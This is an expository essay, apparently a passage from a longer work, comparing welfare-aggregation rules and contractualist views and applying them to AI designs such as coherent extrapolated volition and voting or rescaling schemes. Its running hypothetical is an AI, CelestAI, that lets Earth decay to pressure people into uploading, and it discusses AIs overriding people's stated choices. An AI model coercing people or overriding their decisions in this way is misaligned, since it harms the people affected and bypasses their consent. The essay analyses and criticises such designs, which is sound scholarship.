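The **average** is Harsanyi's own rule. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, a forum post, quotes his argument that a rational person with an equal chance of being anyone must rank outcomes by the arithmetic mean of everyone's utilities. With 100 people in both policies, the average and the total rank them the same way. The rankings can differ when an AI creates people. If CelestAI made ten friends for each of the 95 who upload under Decay and each friend scored 9,000, the total would rise by more than eight million, but the average would fall from 9,500 to about 9,048, so an AI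 using the average would count these happy friends as a loss. Critics add that whether creating somebody is good would then depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because they are in the average too.

The **Nash product** comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, in which two parties settle on the agreement that maximises the product of their gains. Multiplying scores ranks outcomes the same way as adding their logarithms. Unlike the total, the product doesn't require the AI to find a common unit, because doubling all of one person's scores doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. It would also have helped Cleo in the earlier example, because scores of 9, 9 and 0 have a product of 0, while scores of 5, 5 and 5 have a product of 125. But it does not protect the refusers. Uploading multiplies the scores of 45 people by 250, while Decay divides the scores of five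 people by 8. Keep would have the higher product only if a life on a degraded Earth scored less than about $10^{-20}$.

A single score of exactly zero changes the result because it makes the whole product zero. The main objection to the Nash product is therefore that whoever decides where zero is on the scale can decide what happens to the refusers. If CelestAI counted only what people have beyond life on a degraded Earth, for example, the five would score 0 under Decay, and Keep would win.

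### How much priority the refusers need

Prioritarianism is the view that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. Derek Parfit gave it its name. A family of formulas that takes its name from the economist Anthony Atkinson makes the strength of that priority adjustable:

$$W(x) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_i S_i(x)^{1-\gamma}.$$

The parameter $\gamma$ measures aversion to inequality. When $\gamma$ is 0, the formula gives the total. When it is 1, the sum of logarithms is used instead. As $\gamma$ grows, the ranking approaches maximin.

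For values above 1, Keep wins when

$$8^{\gamma-1} > 10 - 9 \times 250^{-(\gamma-1)}.$$

The 8 is how many times better a liveable Earth is than a degraded one for the five. The 250 is how many times better uploading is for the 45. The 10 is the ratio of all fifty people in these two groups to the five. The condition holds when $\gamma$ is greater than about 2.1. At that level, one more point for somebody with a score of 5 counts about 79 times as much as one more point for somebody with a score of 40. Under the sum of logarithms it counts 8 times as much, so an AI can give substantial priority to people with low scores and still leave the refusers to die on a degraded Earth.

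Making uploading better hardly changes the threshold. When welfare is simply totalled, every extra point for an uploaded life strengthens the case for Decay, but even if that life scored a trillion, the Atkinson rule would still turn against Decay at a $\gamma$ of about 2.1. The number of people who gain matters more. If Decay persuaded 49 of the fifty, leaving one refuser, $\gamma$ would have to exceed about 2.9 for the rule to reject Decay, so refusers are least safe when they are a very small minority.

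If $\gamma$ is read as an attitude to risk, 2.1 is also the point at which a person who does not know which of the fifty they are would turn down the 90% gamble. This leads to the main objection to a strongly prioritarian AI. If all fifty are less cautious than that and want to take the gamble, an AI with $\gamma = 3$ would still refuse it, although each of them expects to benefit. Prioritarians can accept this refusal in order to protect whoever loses, but they must then give up ex ante Pareto.

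### Maximin and having enough

John Rawls is the best-known defender of **maximin**, though he applied it to a society's institutions and to goods such as income, not to satisfaction scores. He too imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but he did not let them use probabilities. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) treats the disagreement as one about how to decide without probabilities, and lists four possible rules. Two of them favour Decay. One treats all 100 positions as equally likely, and the other minimises the largest possible regret, which is 9,960 points under Keep and only 35 under Decay. Maximin favours Keep. Hurwicz's rule, which weighs the best possible result against the worst, also favours Keep if it gives the worst any weight, because the best result is 10,000 under both policies.

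Rawls's case for choosing by maximin behind the veil also rests on conditions that only partly hold here. Two of them, quoted in Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence*, are that the chooser cares very little for gains above the guaranteed minimum and that the rejected alternatives have outcomes one can hardly accept. Dying on a degraded planet fits the second condition, but the first fails because a person would care more than a little about 9,960 extra points. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) separates maximin as a standard of fairness from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and gives reasons for the standard that do not depend on the rule. A refuser could therefore appeal to maximin as fair without claiming that it is always prudent.

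Harsanyi argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that the principle leads to absurd decisions. Its main fault is that it gives no weight to gains for anyone but the worst off. Suppose that people on Earth miss the neighbours who have uploaded, and that all 100 would score 41 if CelestAI had never offered uploading. Maximin ranks that world above Keep, even though each of the fifty who wanted to leave would score 9,959 points lower and each of the others only one point higher. The Atkinson rule is less extreme, and ranks Keep above both alternatives for any $\gamma$ between about 2.1 and 29.

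Maximin can also give the refusers no weight. If a hermit scored 1 under both policies, the lowest score would be 1 either way, and an AI following maximin would have no reason to prefer Keep. Leximin, a refinement of maximin, fixes this by comparing the second-lowest scores when the lowest are equal, then the third-lowest, and so on. An AI following leximin would choose Keep because the second-lowest score is 40 under Keep and 5 under Decay.

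Under a **sufficiency** rule, all that matters is whether people have enough. Harry Frankfurt defended the idea in 1987, arguing that it isn't morally important for everyone to have the same. With the threshold at 30, everybody has enough under Keep, and five people don't under Decay. The usual objection is that any particular threshold is hard to justify, and the refusers' fate depends on it. At 50, everyone who stays on Earth under Keep falls short, so an AI that minimised the number of people below the threshold would choose Decay, which leaves five below it instead of fifty. Counting how far each person falls short helps only slightly, because the AI would still choose Decay once the threshold passed about 44. The refusers would therefore be in more danger from an AI that set the threshold high.

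None of these rules ensures full satisfaction for everyone. Those that select Keep guarantee the refusers a score of 40, which may be far below what they wanted. Someone who refused so that she could grow old among her neighbours still loses the fifty who leave. Keeping those fifty on Earth for her sake would deny them the life they had chosen.

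## Scanlon's transmitter room and the limits on adding up small gains

The rules compared so far rank whole sets of scores. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon instead asks what each person could object to. His best-known example involves a football match.

Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes the transmitter room case from Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. Electrical equipment has fallen on a man named Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, mashing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Freeing him requires turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. Many people are watching a World Cup match that still has an hour to run, and his injury will not get worse if he waits. Should we free him now or after the match?

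A total optimiser would compare the viewers' combined loss with Jones's. Suppose an hour of shocks takes 500 points off Jones's score and missing part of the match takes 0.001 off each viewer's. If more than 500,000 people are watching, their combined loss is larger than his, so the AI leaves him under the equipment. Scanlon expects readers to find this wrong however large the audience is.

Bertram doubts that most people share this conviction. A commenter on his post suggests instead that we should free Jones because he faces a harm, while the viewers would only miss a benefit. But many people react the same way when both sides face harms. Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017) describes a choice between saving one person from death and saving a larger number from a mild headache. Many people would save the one person however many others would get headaches, but would instead save a large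 enough number of people from paralysis. In *Partial Aggregation*, Kneer and Viehoff ran three experiments with 383 participants and found that this combination of judgements is widespread.

### The separateness of persons

John Rawls in 1971 and Robert Nozick in 1974 offered an explanation of what is wrong with adding up gains and losses across people. Jones might accept an hour of pain today to avoid a worse illness next year, because he himself would benefit. In the transmitter room, he suffers the pain while other people watch the football, and no larger being made up of everybody experiences both and comes out ahead. Rawls thought that utilitarians ignore this "separateness of persons" when they apply the kind of trade-off that makes sense within one life to a whole society.

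Temkin (2009), in *Aggregation within lives*, suspects that this diagnosis has misled people, because limits on adding up gains sometimes apply within a single life too. Suppose someone offers you a year of torture followed by an immensely long life with a slightly nicer dessert every day. You might refuse however many desserts there were, and the choice involves only you. If that refusal makes sense, the problem in the transmitter room may be that tiny pleasures can't make up for agony, whoever gets them.

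Some utilitarians reject the charge. *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* describes a utilitarian who has a separate desire for each person's well-being and feels a distinct loss whenever one of them is harmed. This utilitarian would regret what happened to Jones in particular, but would still leave him there if enough people were watching.

### Comparing complaints one by one

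Scanlon's theory, contractualism, counts an act as wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so the viewers can't pool their complaints. We compare Jones's loss of 500 with one viewer's loss of 0.001. No single viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as his, so we free him at once.

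If $L_i(x)$ is what person $i$ loses when we choose $x$ rather than the alternative, a total optimiser picks the option with the smaller sum of losses. Someone who compares complaints one by one picks the option with the smaller maximum,

$$\max_i L_i(x).$$

Comparing individual losses differs from maximin, which ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares. If either a person with a score of 1,000 must lose 100 points or a person with a score of 10 must lose one, maximin favours sparing the second person, while comparing losses favours sparing the first.

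Derek Parfit thought that the ban on pooling leads to plainly false conclusions. In one of his cases, a woman named Blue and a million others will all die at 30. We can let Blue live to 70, or let her and the others live to 35. Each of the others has only five years at stake, so by the one-by-one method we should give Blue her 40 extra years and forgo more than five million years of life. In another case, we can spare one person a hundred years of agony, or spare each of a million people a hundred years minus a day. The method tells us to spare the one person, because her complaint is stronger by a day.

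Contractualists have replied that the two complaints in the second case may be equally strong, since a principle that allows a person to suffer for a century minus a day could be just as objectionable as one that allows a full century. Parfit agreed that we might spare Blue 100 days of pain rather than spare any number of others 10 days each, but he thought the reason was that she would otherwise be much worse off than they were. If everyone faced 100 days of pain, he thought it would be clearly wrong to spare her all of it instead of sparing everyone 10 days.

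### Taurek's coin

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, went further and denied that numbers matter even when everyone's loss is the same. In his example, summarised by Lawlor (2006) in *Taurek, numbers and probabilities*, David needs all of a life-saving drug and five other people need a fifth of it each. Taurek saw no duty to save the five, since no one stands to lose more than one life. *Taurek's Three Arguments* suggests that on this view flipping a coin might be apt, because it shows equal concern by giving all six the same chance.

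Parts of Taurek's argument seem to lead to implausible conclusions. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, discusses a passage about a choice between saving one stranger's life and saving another's arm. Taurek says that the man whose arm is at risk would be permitted to save it, and that what we ought to do must be the same as what he ought to do. It follows that we have no duty to save the life rather than the arm. An obvious reply is that people may give their own limbs a priority that a bystander may not.

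Most people think that a lifeguard who can reach only one of two rocks should go to the one with five swimmers rather than the one with a single swimmer. Contractualists find this hard to explain, because the lone swimmer's complaint is as strong as that of any of the five. Some treat the extra swimmers as tie-breakers. One swimmer on each rock would balance out, leaving four of the five with unopposed claims. If the lifeguard tossed a coin, each of those four could complain that their presence had made no difference to the decision.

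*Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) notes that Scanlon and the philosopher Michael Otsuka disagree about whether this argument tacitly depends on adding up people's claims. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, aims to show that a morality justifiable to each individual can make the number of people matter without counting them directly. *Don’t Count on Taurek* objects to the coin toss on different grounds, arguing that people who ignore numbers end up making inconsistent choices.

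Tie-breaking also doesn't apply when the losses are unequal. If the lone swimmer will die and a thousand others will each lose both legs, none of their claims exactly balances his, so someone who wants to save the thousand needs another reason.

### Limited aggregation, step by step

Limited aggregation is the view that many smaller claims may be added up against a large one only if each is close enough to it in size. Scanlon called such claims "relevant" to the larger one. Frances Kamm defends a similar principle, that some losses are too small to consider when much more is at stake for someone else.

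Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, gives the best-known version, Aggregate Relevant Claims. Tomlin sets out its five steps, which in slightly simpler words are:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help. Someone with nothing at stake has none.
2. Claims compete if we can't satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more its holder would gain, and the worse off the holder would be without help.
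4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. We choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

Suppose a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest one against it. Jones's claim is 500, so the viewers' claims, which are each below 50, don't count, however many viewers there are. If turning off the transmitter would instead cause ten patients in a nearby hospital to lose 100 points each, their claims would count. Together they would outweigh Jones's claim by 1,000 to 500, and we would leave him where he is.

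The cut-off of a tenth is invented, and a rule of this kind needs some reason for drawing any line. Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, proposes that we count a claim if we could sympathise with its holder's wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. We can sympathise with a woman who saves herself from paralysis rather than save a stranger's life, but much less easily with someone who lets a stranger die to avoid a headache.

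### Norcross's chain from headaches to deaths

In *Comparing harms*, Norcross (1997) argues that enough headaches can outweigh a death, at least for consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their outcomes are. The argument uses a series of harms, each slightly milder than the last. Some number of injuries nearly as bad as death is worse than one death. Some larger number of slightly milder injuries is worse than those, and so on down to headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, so that A is worse than C whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then some number of headaches is worse than one death. If there were 20 steps and each multiplied the number of people by ten, that number would be $10^{20}$.

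Carlson (2008) replies in *Aggregating harms* that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption. The chain needs more than the claim that every harm can be outweighed by enough slightly milder ones, because harms could keep getting milder for ever without becoming as mild as a headache, just as the numbers 1½, 1¼, 1⅛ and so on never reach 1.

A second argument, in *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), does not need the long chain. Norcross starts from the judgement that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one in a million risk of death, which would kill five of them on average. Most people would also rather run a risk that small than have a headache all day, so the five million risks seem better than five million headaches. Together, these judgements imply that one death is better than five million headaches.

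Someone who compares complaints could reject the first judgement, since each of the five million has only a tiny risk to complain of. But the same reasoning causes trouble in a case from the philosopher Emma Curran, described in the forum post *Summary*. We can either save ten patients almost certainly or fund AI safety research in a country where 100 million people each face a one in a million risk of death. If the research removed the whole risk, it would save 100 lives on average. Yet each of the ten patients has a far stronger claim than anyone in the country if we judge claims by each person's prospects beforehand. We could instead judge them by what eventually happens to people, but Curran argues that this version also prohibits many efforts to protect the long-term future.

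Defenders of limited aggregation can also accept each step of the chain but reject its conclusion. They would save ten people from a severe impairment rather than one from death, and a hundred from a mild impairment rather than the ten, but they would save the one from death rather than the hundred. Tomlin finds such a cycle much less troubling for choices than for judgements about which outcome is better, and shows that even a utilitarian can face one. For example, three candidates, A, B and C, might be competing for a prize. Everyone else would be happiest if A won, then B, then C, but C would be miserable to lose to A. In a series of two-way contests, a utilitarian would pick A over B, B over C and C over A.

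### Tomlin's lifeboat and Horton's dilemma

Tomlin's own objections arise when people on the same side have claims of different sizes. Voorhoeve's fourth step compares each claim with the strongest claim "competing" with it, which can mean either the strongest claim in the whole situation or the strongest claim on the other side.

On the first reading, adding a dying person to a group can make the group less worth saving. For example, a lifeboat crew can save either 100 people from mild impairment or ten from severe impairment, and their ethics advisor sends them to the 100. The crew then learn that there is also a dying person among the 100. Mild impairments are not relevant to a death, so the 100 claims no longer count. Severe impairments are relevant to a death, and ten of them outweigh it, so the advisor tells the crew to turn around and save the ten.

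The second reading avoids this but has an equally strange result. Suppose that ten people facing severe impairment narrowly outweigh one dying person. We then add one person facing a mild impairment to the dying person's side and a billion such people to the other. The one mild impairment counts because the strongest claim against it is only a severe impairment, but the billion don't count because the strongest claim against them is a death. The one extra claim can tip the balance, in which case we save the dying person and the one person facing a mild impairment instead of the ten and the billion.

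Joe Horton's 2018 "fatal dilemma" combines these difficulties. Hart (2024) explains it with hospital wards in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. Four lost limbs balance a death, and four lost fingers balance a case of paraplegia, but no number of lost fingers is relevant to a death.

| First ward | Second ward | Ward to help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 death | 5 lost limbs | Second |
| 100 cases of paraplegia | 1,000 lost fingers | Second |
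| 1 death and 100 cases of paraplegia | 5 lost limbs and 1,000 lost fingers | First, according to Hart |

Each ward in the third row combines the two wards above it. If we help the second ward in this row as well, we face the first half of the dilemma. Before the patients with threatened limbs and paraplegia arrived, the choice was between one death and 1,000 fingers, and we would have saved the life. It would be absurd to switch because 100 people with paraplegia joined the dying man while only five people with threatened limbs joined the other side. If we help the first ward, we face the other half, because two wards that each lost separately would win when merged.

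Hart thinks we should help the first ward and accept the second half of the dilemma, since no version of limited aggregation can avoid it. He proposes matching claims with the closest relevant claims on the other side. In the merged wards, the paraplegia cancels out the lost limbs, nothing is left that could outweigh the death, and the fingers stay irrelevant. Merging can change the result, just as a football team of weaker players who play well together can beat a team of stronger individuals.

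Horton objected that the right choice could then depend on the length of someone's arms. If there is one pair of buttons for the first two wards and another pair for the next two, a person who can reach both pairs at once seems to face the merged case, while someone with shorter arms faces two separate ones. Hart answers that reach makes no difference. With the buttons, we can save the limbs and still choose freely between helping the people with paraplegia and saving the fingers. In the merged wards, saving the limbs means not helping the people with paraplegia.

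Horton later raised a related problem about series of decisions, and Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, points out that it arises even without risk. Suppose an AI makes a million decisions, one for each of a million people. Each time, it can spare that person a loss of 100 points or spare everybody a loss of 0.001. If it compares individual complaints, it always helps the one person. Everyone then avoids a single loss of 100 but loses 0.001 a million times, or 1,000 points. Each person would have been 900 points better off if the AI had minimised the total loss each time. Wu defends comparing complaints by rejecting the principles that connect separate choices to a verdict on the whole series. The AI could also treat the million decisions as one policy, in which case everyone would have the same complaint against a policy of always helping the one.

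Philosophers are still working on the view. *The Relevance View* (Mann 2026), a thesis from the Australian National University, starts from the same mixed judgements about when weaker claims may combine, and *Relevance Rides Again?* assesses a newer version that matches claims in sequence. The lifeboat and ward cases are serious problems for turning limited aggregation into an exact rule for an AI. They are weaker evidence against freeing Jones, because all the viewers in his case have the same tiny claim and the different versions of the view give the same answer.

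### The refusers' complaints against Decay

Comparing complaints one by one favours Decay, so it does not protect the five people who never upload. Each of them loses 35 points under Decay, but each of the 45 who would have changed their minds forgoes 9,960 under Keep. The strongest complaint therefore belongs to one of the 45.

Comparing complaints one by one can even be worse for refusers than the sum. Suppose that only one person would change her mind if Earth decayed and that a billion others never would. The sum favours Keep once there are 285 firm refusers, but this method favours Decay however many there are. Limited aggregation doesn't help them either, since each refuser's complaint of 35 is about 0.35% of the persuadable person's 9,960 and is probably too small to be relevant. The refusers are now in the position of the football fans, and the persuadable person is in Jones's.

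Voorhoeve's third step softens this, because it strengthens the claims of people who are badly off. If we weight the points by the Atkinson formula from the comparison of rules, a firm refuser has the strongest single claim once aversion to inequality passes about 1.3. Decay became the worse option by weighted sum only at about 2.1.

All of this assumes that the 45 have a complaint against Keep. Under Keep they are free to upload, but they choose to stay. They could only complain that CelestAI didn't make their homes bad enough to change their minds. Suppose a landlord turns off the heating so that a tenant will move to a nicer flat. The tenant may be glad afterwards, but leaving the heating on would hardly have wronged the tenant. If people have no claim to be pressed into a gain they don't want, Voorhoeve's first step excludes the 45. Only the five losses of 35 then remain, so Keep wins.

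CelestAI could answer that contractualism concerns what people could reasonably reject, whether or not they actually object, so someone who stays only because she is mistaken about uploading may still have a complaint. But she could reasonably ask only for good evidence.

CelestAI could also say that the five brought their losses on themselves, since they were free to upload. Scanlon discusses a city that has to move hazardous waste. Officials put up barriers and warn everyone to stay indoors, but one curious resident climbs over and damages her lungs. The city has not wronged her, because it did enough to let her avoid the danger. The refusers differ from her in two ways. Leaving the waste where it was would have been more dangerous for everyone, whereas CelestAI could have kept Earth liveable. The resident could also have stayed safe by staying at home, while the refusers can escape the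 decay only by uploading, which is what they want to avoid.

CelestAI lets Earth decay in order to put pressure on people, while the city wanted nobody to get hurt. Scanlon can't rely on that difference directly, because he thinks that intentions don't normally determine whether an act is permissible. But he can appeal to the principle behind the act, since people may reject a principle because of how it treats them as well as what it takes from them. All fifty people who would stay under Keep, including the 45 who would later be happy as ponies, have a reason to object to a principle that lets a powerful AI spoil people's homes until they agree to leave.

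### When billions each want a little of Earth

The refusers have a much stronger case against people who have already uploaded and would each gain very little from Earth's resources. If scores rise in proportion to energy, maximising the total would mean taking Earth's sunlight from a lone refuser, although sparing it would lower the scores of the 8 billion uploaded people by only about 0.0000045 points each. Compared one by one, the refuser's complaint of 35 points is nearly eight million times as strong as anyone else's. Scanlon also defends a duty to prevent something very bad from happening to another person when this requires only a slight or moderate sacrifice, and the sacrifice here would be very slight.

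Earth's matter is a harder case. If the AI can build only with the Sun's planets and scores rise in proportion to mass, leaving Earth intact takes about 22 points from each uploaded person, which is substantial compared with 35. Someone who compares complaints one by one would still spare Earth. But on most versions of limited aggregation, a 22-point loss would be relevant, and 8 billion such losses easily outweigh the refusers' complaints.

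| Choice | Sum | Complaints one by one | Limited aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 would change their minds, 5 firm refusers | Decay | Decay | Decay |
| 1 would change her mind, 300 firm refusers | Keep | Decay | Decay |
| Earth's sunlight, 1 refuser | Take it | Spare it | Spare it |
| Earth's matter, 1 refuser | Take it | Spare it | Take it |

The first two rows use unweighted points and assume that the people who would change their minds have a claim.

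Under limited aggregation, the refusers' safety depends on how many people share the gain. If a thousand times as many uploaded people shared a thousand times as much matter, each would lose only 0.022 points by leaving Earth alone. The total loss would still be 180 billion points, but each claim would now be too small to count, so a single refuser could keep the planet.

Small sacrifices can also add up within one life. An uploaded person loses almost nothing by giving up 0.0000045 points for one refuser, but after about eight million similar concessions she has lost more than 35 points, and her complaint is as strong as that of anyone she helped. An AI that compared complaints would have to keep track of how much she had already given up.

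Counting the complaints of possible people could reverse the result. Each mind the AI could create with the sunlight would have a whole life at stake, which might be worth far more than 35 points. If so, even one of them would have a stronger complaint than the refuser, unless, as the person-affecting view suggests, nobody can complain about never having been created.

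## AI designs that combine everyone's wishes

The rules for weighing complaints apply only once somebody has listed the options and scored them for each person. An AI's designer also has to specify how the AI turns billions of people's wishes into a single plan. Some methods that sound fair would let it ignore or harm a large part of humanity.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) put forward in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as a goal for a superintelligent AI. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. The AI would work out what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wish they were. These wants are idealised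 preferences, except that the AI would also predict how people's views would develop as they grew up together. It would then act where the results agree.

Yudkowsky wanted agreement to depend on how strong and clear people's preferences are, not only on how many people hold them. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. He also made it easier to block an action than to get one carried out. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

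These rules would help a refuser resist forced uploading, because she objects strongly and clearly and the AI needs little agreement to leave her alone. They would do less to keep Earth liveable for her. Running farms and hospitals is a specific, lasting project, so it needs wider agreement, unless the AI regards their decay as something to prevent.

The AI also gives more weight to a refuser's extrapolated volition than to what she says. Yudkowsky thinks a human helper should give way when a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people extrapolate badly and are too keen to run each other's lives. He doesn't apply this limit to the AI. It gives some weight to a refuser's present decision, but may override it if a wiser version of her would be horrified by it.

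Yudkowsky thought that someone who argues with their own extrapolated volition may be resisting a conclusion they would otherwise have reached. But he gave the AI's verdict no moral authority and would not feel obliged to change his own mind to match it. Dissenters may therefore keep their opinions, though the AI may still act against them.

Even the rules that favour objectors are provisional. Yudkowsky added a note to the essay calling it obsolete after two days. He now thought that a large enough majority might need the power to rewrite the AI's starting rules without compromise. If 80% of people remained selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, which he called "a real possibility". His list of future developments that might shock people today includes uploading everyone, whether they like it or not.

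One reader was uncomfortable that the design could let a majority disenfranchise a minority, or let the AI coerce individuals. Yudkowsky still refused to write a list of inalienable rights into the AI's starting rules. He thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and that programmers who imposed their own list would be taking over the world. He expected humanity's extrapolated volition to add a bill of rights itself. In case it didn't, he suggested a Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or switch the AI off.

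He also rejected an AI that gives each individual their own wish from the start. People could move from a collective system to an individual one, but not back, because individuals who each controlled only their own share could not redesign the system that divided them. He worried, too, that an infant's own extrapolated wants might not include growing up.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page by Yudkowsky, is more encouraging for people who refuse uploading. It says that the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips if nearly everyone would object to that, but should not interfere with pizza toppings if people disagree about them. If the AI treated uploading like a pizza topping, each person could decide whether to be uploaded.

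The page also suggests a check in case 90% of people turn out to be selfish. The extrapolated volition of the people who contributed to building the AI could accept or reject humanity's. If it rejected the result, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else if given the power. If it rejected the second result too, the AI would shut down. This would help refusers only if the contributors' wiser selves cared enough about them to reject a plan that left them out.

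### A vote that a solid majority always wins

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg (2025) tests several ways of turning extrapolated wishes into decisions. One comes from voting theory. An option is a Condorcet winner if it would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote, and a Condorcet AI always chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one.

Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be mildly nice if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. The majority's favourite option wins every one-on-one vote 51 to 49, so the AI carries it out. Letting people vote on lotteries over outcomes doesn't help the minority, because the majority would rather have its favourite for certain than take any gamble.

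In ordinary politics, a narrow majority with only a weak wish to persecute a minority has good reason not to try, because trying might start a civil war. Cederborg points out that a powerful AI removes that risk, so under the same voting rule the majority can persecute the minority without giving anything up.

A total optimiser would do better here than the Condorcet AI, because it counts how much people care. If 51 uploaded people would each gain 0.01 points from taking Earth's matter and 49 refusers would each lose 35, the total gain would be 0.51 points and the total loss 1,715. The total optimiser would therefore leave Earth alone, even though the Condorcet AI would take its matter.

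A straight vote could choose Keep over Decay, even though Decay has the larger total. The 50 people who upload under either policy score 10,000 each way, so they have no reason to vote for Decay. The 45 who would upload only if Earth decayed prefer Keep by their present values, and so do the five who never upload. If the first 50 abstain, Keep wins by 50 votes to none. But the refusers are safe only while the uploaded people don't oppose them. Once 51 of the 100 have uploaded, they can win any vote on which they all agree.

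### Rescaled scores and the man who wants one thing

One way to normalise people's scores is to rescale them so that each person's scores have the same variance, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The aim is to stop people from gaining influence just by using bigger numbers. Cederborg shows that this method can instead give one person control of everything.

His example is a man named Bob, who gives the maximum score to exactly one option and the minimum to all the rest. Suppose there are $n$ options, which all count equally in the variance, and that Bob scores his favourite 1 and the others 0. His average is $1/n$, and his standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is $\sqrt{n-1}/n$. Dividing his scores by that number makes the gap between his favourite and everything else

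$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{n-1}} \approx \sqrt n.$$

Someone who scores half the options 1 and the other half 0 has a standard deviation of ½, so their gap is only 2. In general, a person who likes a fraction $p$ of the options has a gap of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

| Share of options the person likes | Gap after rescaling |
|---|---|
| Half | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 1 in $10^{21}$ | 32 billion |

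With $10^{21}$ options, Bob's gap outweighs the combined gaps of about 16 billion people who each like half the options. That is twice as many people as in the earlier example of a fully uploaded humanity. The AI would choose Bob's favourite option even if all of them hated it.

A superintelligent AI could easily have that many options. For example, it might choose a successor AI in which each person's representative gets from 0 to $10^{20}$ votes. There are more than $10^{40}$ ways to assign votes to just two people. Most people would find a great many of these designs almost as good as their favourite and a great many almost as bad as their least favourite. Bob, however, wants one exact design and regards every other as equally bad.

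Other measures of spread don't solve the problem. If the AI divided scores by their average distance from the person's median score, Bob's gap would be about $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$, and a little over 16 billion options would let him outweigh 8 billion people. Setting everyone's worst option at 0 and best at 10 would solve it, because Bob's gap would be 10, the same as anyone else's. Grouping similar options would also help. If the AI sorted everything it could do into 100 kinds, Bob would outweigh only five people.

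Cederborg notes that the same rescaling is much safer when one person uses it to weigh several moral theories, because that person is usually choosing between a few actions. With ten options, a theory that approves of only one has a gap of about 3.3 between that option and the rest.

Bob resembles the utility monster that Robert Nozick described in 1974, a being that gains far more from whatever it receives than other people lose by giving it up. A utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to the monster. The insatiable person who would get all the spare energy in the solar system is a milder version of the monster. But the monster is assumed to really gain that much, whereas Bob may care about his favourite option no more than other people care about theirs. Bob's large score comes from the rescaling, so a utilitarian who accepted the monster's claim would have no similar reason to accept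 his.

A refuser's influence would depend on how specific her wishes were. If she wanted one particular farm and thought everything else equally bad, she could outvote the whole uploaded population. She would have far less influence if she could be happy in any of a thousand valleys, although she would then be much easier to satisfy.

A person who hates only one option has the same gap as a person who likes only one. Suppose a refuser would accept anything except uploading. If the AI considers a million options and only one uploads her, her gap is 1,000, and she could block that option even if 500 people with gaps of 2 wanted it. If half the options upload her, her gap is only 2. Her protection therefore weakens as the AI considers more ways of uploading her, even though her objection is just as strong.

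### Bargaining as if a random vote decided

In the parliamentary version of CEV, each person has a delegate who must bargain and vote as if the AI would pick one vote at random and carry it out, although it doesn't actually do so. A majority that is certain to win has no need to compromise, but under this rule a large group has a reason to make concessions to a small one.

Nick Bostrom suggested the parliamentary model in 2009 for a person unsure which moral theory is right, and Arbital adopts it for CEV. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, also favour a parliamentary approach to alignment. The model is attractive for CEV because people can use their limited influence on what matters most to them. For example, a few people who care strongly about animals could protect them if most people had no strong wish to hurt animals.

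In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Cederborg found that this procedure rewards people who want to harm others. He imagines a few fanatics who think everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment possible. Their delegates would vote for that punishment unless they were offered something they preferred to a small chance of it. The heretics' delegates would therefore agree to a lesser punishment to avoid the small chance of the worst one. The lesser punishment could still be horrific if the AI could devise something much worse.

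Yudkowsky conceded the point in a note that he added to the Arbital page in 2023. Suppose that 1% of people would create a Hell for everyone else, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. Score Heaven at 1, Hell at −100 and a future with nothing good or bad in it at 0. If the other 99% all want the same Heaven, each of them expects

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01.$$

This is worse than 0 for the others, so they would give up everything good about the future to avoid the gamble. The fanatics could take all the resources just by agreeing not to do harm. They don't have to bluff, because they really want Hell for the others. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who might miss this problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliable enough to build such an AI.

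The fanatics' power depends on how bad Hell can be. If the lowest possible score were −10, everyone else would expect a score of 0.89 and would have no reason to give up so much. One fanatic among 8 billion people could take everything only if Hell were about 8 billion times as bad as Heaven is good. Cederborg thinks a superintelligent AI could easily come up with something that bad. His example of a *lesser* punishment is to create $10^{15}$ minds that each heretic cares about and torment those minds for $10^{15}$ years.

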